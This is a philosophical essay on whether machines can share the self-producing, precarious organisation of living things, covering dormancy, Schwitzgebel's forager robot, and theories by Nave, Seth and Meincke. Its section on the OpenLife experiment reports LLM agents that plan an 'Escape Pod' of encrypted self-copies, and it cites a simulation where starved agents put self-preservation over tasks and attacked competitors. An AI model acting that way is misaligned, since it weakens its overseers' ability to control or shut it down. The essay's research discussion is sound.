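If a machine is not precarious because it can stop and start again, then some organisms are not precarious either. Certain bacteria form spores that can lie inactive for years. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal that often lives in moss, can dry out until its metabolism is undetectable, then revive when water returns. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, and some have grown into healthy children after decades of storage.

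A frozen embryo does nothing to stay in existence, and thawing restores it much as recharging restores a robot with a flat battery. So Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines is too simple if it means that an organism must be active at every moment.

Di Paolo's test works better for frozen embryos because it compares the system with and without its organisation "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". Freezing changes the physical situation, since at −196 °C the reactions that would break down an embryo almost stop, along with the ones that would repair it. If its metabolism stopped at body temperature, the embryo would soon begin to disintegrate. A robot's parts last after its battery runs flat, even though it stays in the same room at the same temperature.

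Spores are a harder case, because they can survive at ordinary temperatures. But the bacterium first spends several hours building a tough coat and removing water from the spore's core. Tardigrades prepare too, and many die if they dry out too fast. The active cell or animal is precarious, and it uses its metabolism to enter a state in which it is much less precarious for a while.

The ability to restart without help does not distinguish a spore from a robot, so it is no defence of the theory. A spore needs water and nutrients to arrive before it can restart, while a solar robot that shuts down at dusk can start again at dawn without anyone touching it.

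A better way to distinguish a dried tardigrade from a robot with a flat battery is by what each does after it restarts. The revived tardigrade repairs damage that built up while it was dry and resumes replacing its own molecules, whereas the recharged robot resumes work with the same worn gears. Dormancy therefore doesn't remove the distinction between them, but a life-based theorist should probably accept that a tardigrade has no mental life while it is dry.

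### Machines that would lose something

Engineers could build a robot that recharging would not restore. An ordinary computer's working memory holds data only while it has power. If a robot kept everything it had learned in such memory, a flat battery would erase it, and the robot would be untrained when recharged.

A robot's materials can depend on power too. Lab-grown muscle would die if a battery-powered pump stopped bringing it nutrients. EcoBot-III's bacteria would eventually starve if the robot's pumps stayed off, and recharging it would not revive them.

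However, a power cut also ruins the food in a freezer, and we don't call the freezer precarious. The food does nothing to keep the freezer running. A robot's memory might help keep the robot running if the robot could find its charger only by remembering where it was. The memory would then help maintain the charge that preserves it. EcoBot-III and its bacteria depend on each other in a similar way. Both machines would be more precarious than the Beast, although after a failure the robot could be retrained using the same memory chips, and EcoBot-III's pumps could be used with new bacteria.

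Critics have called computer simulations digitally immortal, but *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* argues that if the randomness in a language model is real, no run can be repeated, which could lead to a computational form of precariousness. This seems to confuse being unique with being at risk. A thoroughly shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order nobody has seen before, but it needs nothing to stay in that order.

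### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) replaced the battery with money. They ran six agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agents could write and run code, post online, use payment services and talk to one another. A timer activated each agent at intervals, and every call to its model cost money. The researchers gave the agents no task and counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out.

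They had some reason to expect scarcity to change the agents' behaviour. In a 2025 simulation where language-model agents competed for resources, Masumori and Takashi Ikegami had found that agents short of resources could put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attack competitors. Such behaviour is weak evidence that anything is at stake for a model, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people trying to stay alive.

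The first problem in OpenLife was the cost of waking up. A timer woke one agent every five minutes, including dozens of times overnight. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and together they used most of the daily budget, although the agent only went back to sleep. A robot that uses its charge searching for a charger has the same problem. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote the file that described who it was. The new version began, "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

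The starting balance was 600 dollars, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. On 9 May 2026 the researchers therefore introduced a basic income of 15 dollars a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equalled eight hours of the basic income.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents' software was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and agents have few ways to earn online because many sites require a phone number or proof that the user is human. They add that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it persist.

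People also did much of the work of keeping the agents running. They opened accounts, repaired failures and changed the software, often at the agents' request. The researchers accept that people were partly standing in for an environment where agents could get these things for themselves.

The most lifelike result was a rise in spontaneous activity, which the researchers defined as messages an agent posted when nobody had written to it in the previous 15 minutes. The agents mostly reacted to others at first, and later most of their messages were spontaneous. But the researchers had rewritten the instructions in late April, before the steepest part of the rise. The original software described each agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The new instructions described it as "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers also replaced the labels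 "Assistant" and "User" with "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read.

Masumori and colleagues say they cannot cleanly separate emergent spontaneity from the effect of this new framing. The agents could also find out about the experiment, and several discussed it. Part of what looks like a will to live may therefore be a language model playing the role it was given. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

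### What dies when the money runs out?

If the researchers had let sami's balance fall to zero and stay there, the calls to its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would have stopped. The model would have kept running for other customers, including uro, another of the six agents. Sami's memory, a network of 2,690 linked items by June, would have stayed intact in storage with its other files. After a new payment, the next session could have read them and continued.

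Sami stops in much the same way every time it goes to sleep. The language model retains nothing between sessions, so each session rebuilds the agent from its files. A bankrupt agent differs little physically from a sleeping one, except that nobody has paid for its next wake-up.

The agents developed a plan for a more serious loss, the failure of the computer hosting one of them. Under their "Escape Pod" protocol, once the other agents agreed that the affected agent had died, an encrypted copy of it could move to another machine, whereas a bacterium has no such copy. The researchers could make bankruptcy final by deleting an agent's files and every backup, but the loss would then come from a rule that a person had added, as with the learning agents whose episodes reset.

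The computers that run the models need electricity and cooling, and would stop without them. But a company pays for these out of its income from all its customers, and one agent's 15 dollars a day makes no noticeable difference, so the agent does almost nothing to sustain the computers it depends on.

Part of this gap might close if nyx, the one agent that ran on a local model, had to earn the money for its own computer's electricity. Running out of money would then cut the power, and without power nyx could earn nothing more. Its work and its power supply would depend on each other, as driving and charging did in the Beast. But the computer would remain intact without power, and anyone who paid the bill could start it again.

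## Do these machines share the organisation of living things or imitate it?

An agent that earned its own electricity would still run on a computer that it could not rebuild. No existing machine combines finding energy, learning from bodily deficits and replacing its own worn parts. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a machine that comes close to doing so.

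Schwitzgebel's robot runs on sunlight and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in a leg, it orders a replacement, scans the delivery for compatibility, disconnects the old part and fits the new one. It can eject one of its three processors and run on the other two until another arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks, and it replaces the damaged sections.

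If this robot also learned as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents do, with any fall in its deficits as the reward, it would forage, learn from its needs and renew its own body. We can call this version the forager. Schwitzgebel thinks the robot would be minimally autopoietic even without the learning, while others would say that it only imitates a living thing. The two sides could agree about everything the forager does, so it is a good case for locating their disagreement.

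### Having something at stake

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats even an elaborate robot as an imitation of a living thing, a "tin-can" device that maps inputs to outputs according to a program. It argues that to understand anything, a system "must actually have something at stake". The paper also applies the "tin-can" label to a creature made of biological components if it works the same way, so its objection is to how the robot is organised rather than what it is made of.

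Applied to the forager, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has something at stake only if its activity produces the parts that carry out that activity.
2. Keeping a variable within limits does not produce those parts, even if the variable stands for survival.
3. The forager keeps variables within limits and fits new parts, but factories produce the parts.
4. The forager therefore has nothing at stake.

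Regulating a variable is clearly different from surviving, since the Nao robot's "hydration" could stay perfect while its joints wore out. The further claim that only a self-producing system can have something at stake needs defending.

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) defend a similar claim about agency in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*. They argue that in the simplest organisms, building the body and acting on the surroundings are two aspects of one organisation, separable only in thought. In *E. coli*, for example, hydrogen ions flowing across the membrane turn the flagella, and the same kind of flow drives the production of ATP, the molecule that powers much of the cell's growth.

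A specialised control system, the nervous system, evolved in some groups of larger organisms that depended on movement. It is partly separate from the animal's metabolism, because a nerve signal can make a leg muscle contract without supplying the muscle's energy. But metabolism still builds every neuron and keeps it alive.

A robot's controller is separate in both respects. It can signal to a motor without powering it, and nothing the robot does builds the controller. On this account, an ordinary robot lacks natural agency, and better control would not give it any. The forager comes a little closer because it decides when to replace a processor, but it does so by ordering one from a factory whose machines it does nothing to maintain.

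Moreno and Etxeberria also ask whether engineers could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency could rest on different principles. In a later paper, *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno looks for both the simplest agent we know and the simplest that could exist, including a synthetic one. A machine that lacks natural agency might therefore still have another kind.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto is more pessimistic and adds a historical requirement, since organisms descend from other organisms. They also have to find food, avoid being eaten and synthesise their own chemical components. Soto argues that any agency machines appear to have is that of the people who made them.

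Self-production is a more convincing requirement for agency than ancestry. It is plausible that a robot pursuing needs its designer chose lacks agency because it has no ancestry. But if ancestry were strictly necessary, even a chemist's perfect copy of a bacterium would lack agency.

### Why Nave wants more than precariousness

In *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) starts from a machine that controls its own power supply, the control centre near Reading that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre lowers prices when supply exceeds demand and calls on reserves, such as the Dinorwig hydroelectric station in Snowdonia, when demand rises. It also forecasts demand and acts in advance.

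The centre itself needs electricity, and its backup generators would run for only a limited time in a blackout, so its regulation depends to some extent on its own success. Nave compares it to the Earth's water cycle, in which evaporation, clouds and rain also depend on one another, though few people now think the weather has motives. In both cases, some activities depend on others. A cell's existence also depends on its activity, because the enzymes and membrane that make metabolism possible would disintegrate without it.

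Nave argues that the usual enactivist definition, operational closure among precarious processes, misses this dependence because it describes how processes keep one another going but not how they produce the structures that channel them. Di Paolo similarly remarks that a living system produces its own preconditions, but Nave wants the definition itself to include that idea.

The replacement is closure of constraints, which Nave takes from Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint channels a process without being used up while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards, but it eventually breaks down and the cell has to make another.

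Three constraints form a closed set if the first channels a process that renews the second, the second channels one that renews the third, and the third channels one that renews the first. The water cycle fails this test at some of its most important constraints. Mountains, for example, affect where rain falls by forcing moist air upwards, but the cycle does not build them.

The forager also fails it. Its motors, magnets and processors channel its activity, but factories renew them. The forager still fails even though it would fall apart without power, because the pieces would be working modules that a person could put back together.

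Nave also claims that organisms depend on replacing their material, and that what they can do changes in ways nobody could specify in advance. In evolution, for example, feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm long before they helped any animal fly, and a complete list of their uses at that time would not have included flight. Nave argues that no fixed set of parts or equations can define an organism, because both its parts and its possibilities change.

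The forager replaces its material only when something breaks. It would be better off if its parts lasted for ever, whereas a cell whose molecules never changed could not metabolise. Schwitzgebel suggests a variation in which the robot lives in acid and has to keep coating its shell with lacquer from a refillable bag. That robot would have to renew its shell constantly, but not its other parts, and someone else would have to make the lacquer.

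The requirement for open-ended change also counts against the forager, because the robot rejects any part that does not match its existing design. Schwitzgebel included this check to make the robot more like an organism that keeps out intruders, but it also prevents the robot from acquiring a new kind of organ.

Open-ended change is a less convincing requirement for agency than self-production. A bacterium may live and divide doing only what a biologist could have listed beforehand, yet it still has to find food. It is also difficult to tell whether a change was unpredictable or merely not predicted.

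### Seth on consciousness

Cognition and consciousness are different. An enactivist may call a bacterium cognitive because it responds to sugar according to its own needs, without claiming that it has experiences. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive.

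Seth's argument begins with the theory that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to regulate it. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are tied to this regulation.

The same regulation goes on inside individual cells, which also continually regenerate their own material. Neurons may sometimes fire partly to maintain themselves, by preventing damaging chemicals from building up. If so, there may be no clear division between what a brain does and what it is made of, and a program that copied only the brain's computations could leave out something essential.

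Seth relies on the difference between simulating a thing and realising it. Simulating rain on a computer doesn't make anything wet. But a good enough simulation of intelligence may itself be intelligent, because intelligence is largely a matter of what a system can do. A simulated brain would be conscious only if the right computations are enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts.

This distinction counts heavily against the Nao's hydration but less against the forager, whose battery and joints are real. Seth accepts that a physical robot could have real, though non-biological, homeostasis because it has to maintain its energy and structure, but he denies that this would be autopoiesis. On this view, conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though it need not be made of carbon. Seth does not claim that all living things are conscious, and he describes the case as "not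 watertight".

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees that consciousness has a biological basis but rejects Seth's emphasis on prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which can spend decades in its den catching passing prey. Staying there keeps its life predictable and its body in good order. But no female will ever come to the den, so the spider can mate only if it leaves and accepts the risks outside.

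Seth had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction is not a way of keeping anything the same. Corals, for instance, release eggs and sperm into the sea at what may be the right moment and never register whether it worked.

This is also a useful criticism of homeostatic robots. If the forager is rewarded only for reducing its deficits, it has no reason to do anything like leaving the den to mate, so its motives are narrower than a spider's. It could still have a living organisation, since autopoiesis does not require reproduction.

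Critics also object that it is often unclear which property of life is supposed to matter. Schwitzgebel makes this objection in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, and Kleiner develops it into a dilemma in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. If Seth's followers choose a property such as self-maintenance, engineers may soon build it into a machine that few people would call alive. If they keep choosing whichever properties machines still lack, their theory only describes the remaining differences between machines and living things.

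Kleiner avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single mathematical description both fits every organism capable of pain and determines when it is in pain. If that is true, engineers could not make a machine conscious by design, because they generally need such a description to build something. But this definition makes the theory very hard to test, because nobody can check every possible description.

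*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious thing could be made of. The Northwestern robot with lab-grown muscle is such a hybrid, and it blurs the line between organism and machine. But its muscle cells already have a living organisation, so it cannot show whether motors and processors could have one.

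### Agency as it could be

In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018), the philosopher Anne Sophie Meincke objects to the claim that robots cannot be agents because they have no metabolism. Meincke grants that this criticism identifies important differences between organisms and existing robots, but finds no empirical or conceptual grounds for drawing conclusions about agency as it could be from agency as we know it.

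The empirical half of this objection is strong. All known organisms metabolise, but they also descend from a common ancestor and share much of their chemistry, so observing more of them cannot show which of these shared features agency requires.

The conceptual half depends on whether agency is more like flight or digestion. Birds, bats and insects fly by flapping their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. A machine that did not break down food, however, would not be digesting. Meincke's opponents have to show that agency is more like digestion. Their best argument is that an action can be good or bad for a system only if the system has to keep producing itself.

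Even if Meincke is right, it doesn't follow that the forager is an agent. She starts from the claim that organisms behave according to norms that arise from their autonomy, and someone would still have to show where the forager's norms come from. Her argument also doesn't settle whether the forager has experience. She later tied experience to the purposiveness of life itself in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness* (2023).

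Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and what its states do, whatever it is made of. Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to autopoiesis, citing Maturana and Varela's statement that a machine's organisation "does not specify the properties of the components". If autopoiesis is a pattern of relations, metal and plastic parts could in principle stand in those relations too.

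This reply is sound but limited, and many defenders of life-based theories accept it. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which argues against machine consciousness, agrees that the criterion does not in principle require any particular material. But it holds to the strict version, which requires a network of processes that makes its own components out of raw matter. The forager does not meet this requirement because it receives finished components.

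Schwitzgebel answers that people also depend on deliveries of nutrients they cannot make. Wyder and colleagues made the same comparison for their Truss Links, and it has the same weakness here, because the forager's motors arrive in working order, while a body has to build its parts from nutrients. Schwitzgebel therefore lets the robot join three pieces into a leg, which he calls manufacturing "in a minimal sense", though this is closer to assembling ready-made parts than to making the material for them.

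Schwitzgebel also suggests that a desktop computer may already be minimally autopoietic, because it draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts its owner to install new hardware. A life-based theorist would probably say this example shows that the definition is too weak, since most household appliances come close to meeting it if having an owner who buys parts is enough.

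### Degrees of self-production

Perhaps the choice between sharing and imitating is too stark. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on metabolism and microbes challenges the idea of a self-producing organism. They want enactivists to moderate their commitment to autopoiesis because animals depend on microbes for development as well as digestion.

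The forager's dependence on a factory seems a less serious problem if no organism produces itself entirely alone, but organisms still make a large share of their own parts. Under good conditions, *E. coli* can build a second *E. coli* from simple nutrients in about 20 minutes, while the forager cannot make even a simple part such as a screw.

Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022), in *Mind the matter*, also think in terms of degree, but they emphasise materials. They criticise the old functionalist assumption that the mind is like software that could run on anything suitably organised. The philosopher Hilary Putnam expressed this view when he remarked that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter.

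If functionalism of this kind places no restrictions on the material, almost anything may count as having a mind. Putnam himself later argued that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton, a simple kind of computing machine. Restricting the material, however, may exclude creatures that we would ordinarily say have minds. Harrison and colleagues propose a middle position, in which different materials can support cognition but only if they allow the right fine-grained processes.

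Harrison and colleagues' preferred candidates are soft robots and active matter, meaning materials whose parts use energy to move or exert force. Some oil droplets, for example, propel themselves through water using a chemical reaction at their surface. Harrison and colleagues follow Man and Damasio in wanting vulnerable robots, and argue that a non-living system comes closer to cognition the more it has to act to remain the kind of system it is.

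Rebuilding the forager out of such materials would probably make it more sensitive to its own condition, and active material might move without a separate motor. But a soft machine does not necessarily produce itself. The Brussels gripper is soft and heals, yet people have to synthesise its polymer. Such materials give engineers a better starting point than rigid modules, but the argument for them does not show that the result would be a self-producing machine.

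### Self-production and information in one theory

Enactivists emphasise self-production, while computational theories of mind emphasise internal states that carry information and select between actions. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to combine the two. They build on a model by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr that distinguishes making components (fabrication) from putting them together into working parts (assembly). A cell does both, making chains of amino acids that then fold and combine into machines such as ribosomes.

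The theorist Howard Pattee used the term semantic closure for an arrangement in which stored information helps to build the machinery that reads it. A gene is only a sequence of chemical units until something reads it, and the machinery that reads genes is itself built according to genes. A foraging robot that stored the plans for its motors would lack this closure if a factory read the plans and built the motors. To achieve closure, the robot would also need plans for machines that could read all the plans and build both the motors and more of these machines.

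López-Díaz and Gershenson add time because the parts of a living system wear out at different rates. Each one must meet a condition that we can write as:

time needed to replace a part < time for which the part works

Suppose an enzyme lasts ten hours and the cell can make another in ten minutes. The cell can then replace the enzyme before it breaks down. The forager can do the same with a motor that lasts two years if a new one arrives in three days. But the cell itself carries out the processes that replace the enzyme, whereas the supplier carries out most of those that replace the motor.

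They then separate four conditions that people often run together. The last column applies them to the forager:

| Condition | What it requires | The forager |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints that make it up | No, it assembles parts but does not fabricate them |
| Goal-directedness | The system acts to maintain its viability | Yes, at least in its behaviour |
| Agency | The system anticipates, from within, how to change its dealings with its surroundings | In part, since it learns to anticipate deficits but lacks the autonomy that grounds biological agency |
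| Open-endedness | The system can rebuild its own sensors, effectors and norms | No, it accepts only parts that fit its design |

A machine can meet one of these conditions well and another poorly. Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell makes its own membrane but hardly acts, while the forager acts a great deal but makes almost nothing, so it would be misleading to call either one simply closer to life. Treating the conditions separately improves on theories that describe differences of degree without specifying what varies.

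López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it had closure, norms and anticipation comparable to those of organisms. They attribute the gap between organisms and present machines to what engineers can currently build rather than to the material. They want researchers to test for each condition separately, and they offer a provisional list of signs to look for. Their mathematics is unfinished because turning their diagrams of what produces what into a probabilistic model requires extra assumptions. They present their own model as only one possibility.

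### Which premise decides?

The forager obtains and fits its working parts but does not produce them. The dispute is over whether this is enough for it to share the organisation of a living thing, or whether a system must produce its own parts, in which case the forager imitates one.

Production is more plausibly part of a living organisation, because it explains why a cell cannot stop and wait, and because the definition would otherwise include desktop computers. The forager therefore lacks the full organisation of an organism, although it has more of it than any existing robot. It is less certain that the forager lacks cognition, because that conclusion also requires the premise that only a self-producing system can have norms of its own. Froese and Ziemke admitted that a similar step does not strictly follow, and Meincke's objection applies to it.

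That further premise would be harder to defend if a forager had a workshop that made motors, processors and all the workshop's own tools from ore and scrap. This machine would meet the strict definition of autopoiesis without any biochemistry. Nave might still object that its parts were too stable, and Seth might doubt that it was conscious, but nobody could say that someone else had made it what it was. Such a workshop is far beyond present engineering, since a single modern chip factory can cost over ten billion dollars and relies on suppliers all over the world.

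Researchers could test how much of itself a machine produces by disabling one of its repair processes and recording which parts fail and whether the machine restores them. They could also compare two foraging robots with identical bodies and programs, one that makes its own parts and one that receives the same parts at the same rate. If the self-producing robot coped better with unfamiliar conditions, that would be evidence that self-production contributes to cognition.

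If the two robots behaved identically, that would count against the idea that organisms are so adaptable because they produce themselves. It would not refute the claim that only the self-producing robot has anything at stake. That claim does not imply a difference in behaviour, so no experiment on the robots alone could settle it.

Testing for consciousness is harder still. Hansen points out that researchers have identified markers of sentience in living systems, where some of them contribute to self-maintenance. Such a marker may be less reliable when engineers reproduce it in a machine that does not maintain itself. For example, a dog that protects an injured paw gives the wound time to heal. If designers copy this behaviour into a robot whose damaged leg cannot heal, the behaviour is much weaker evidence of pain.
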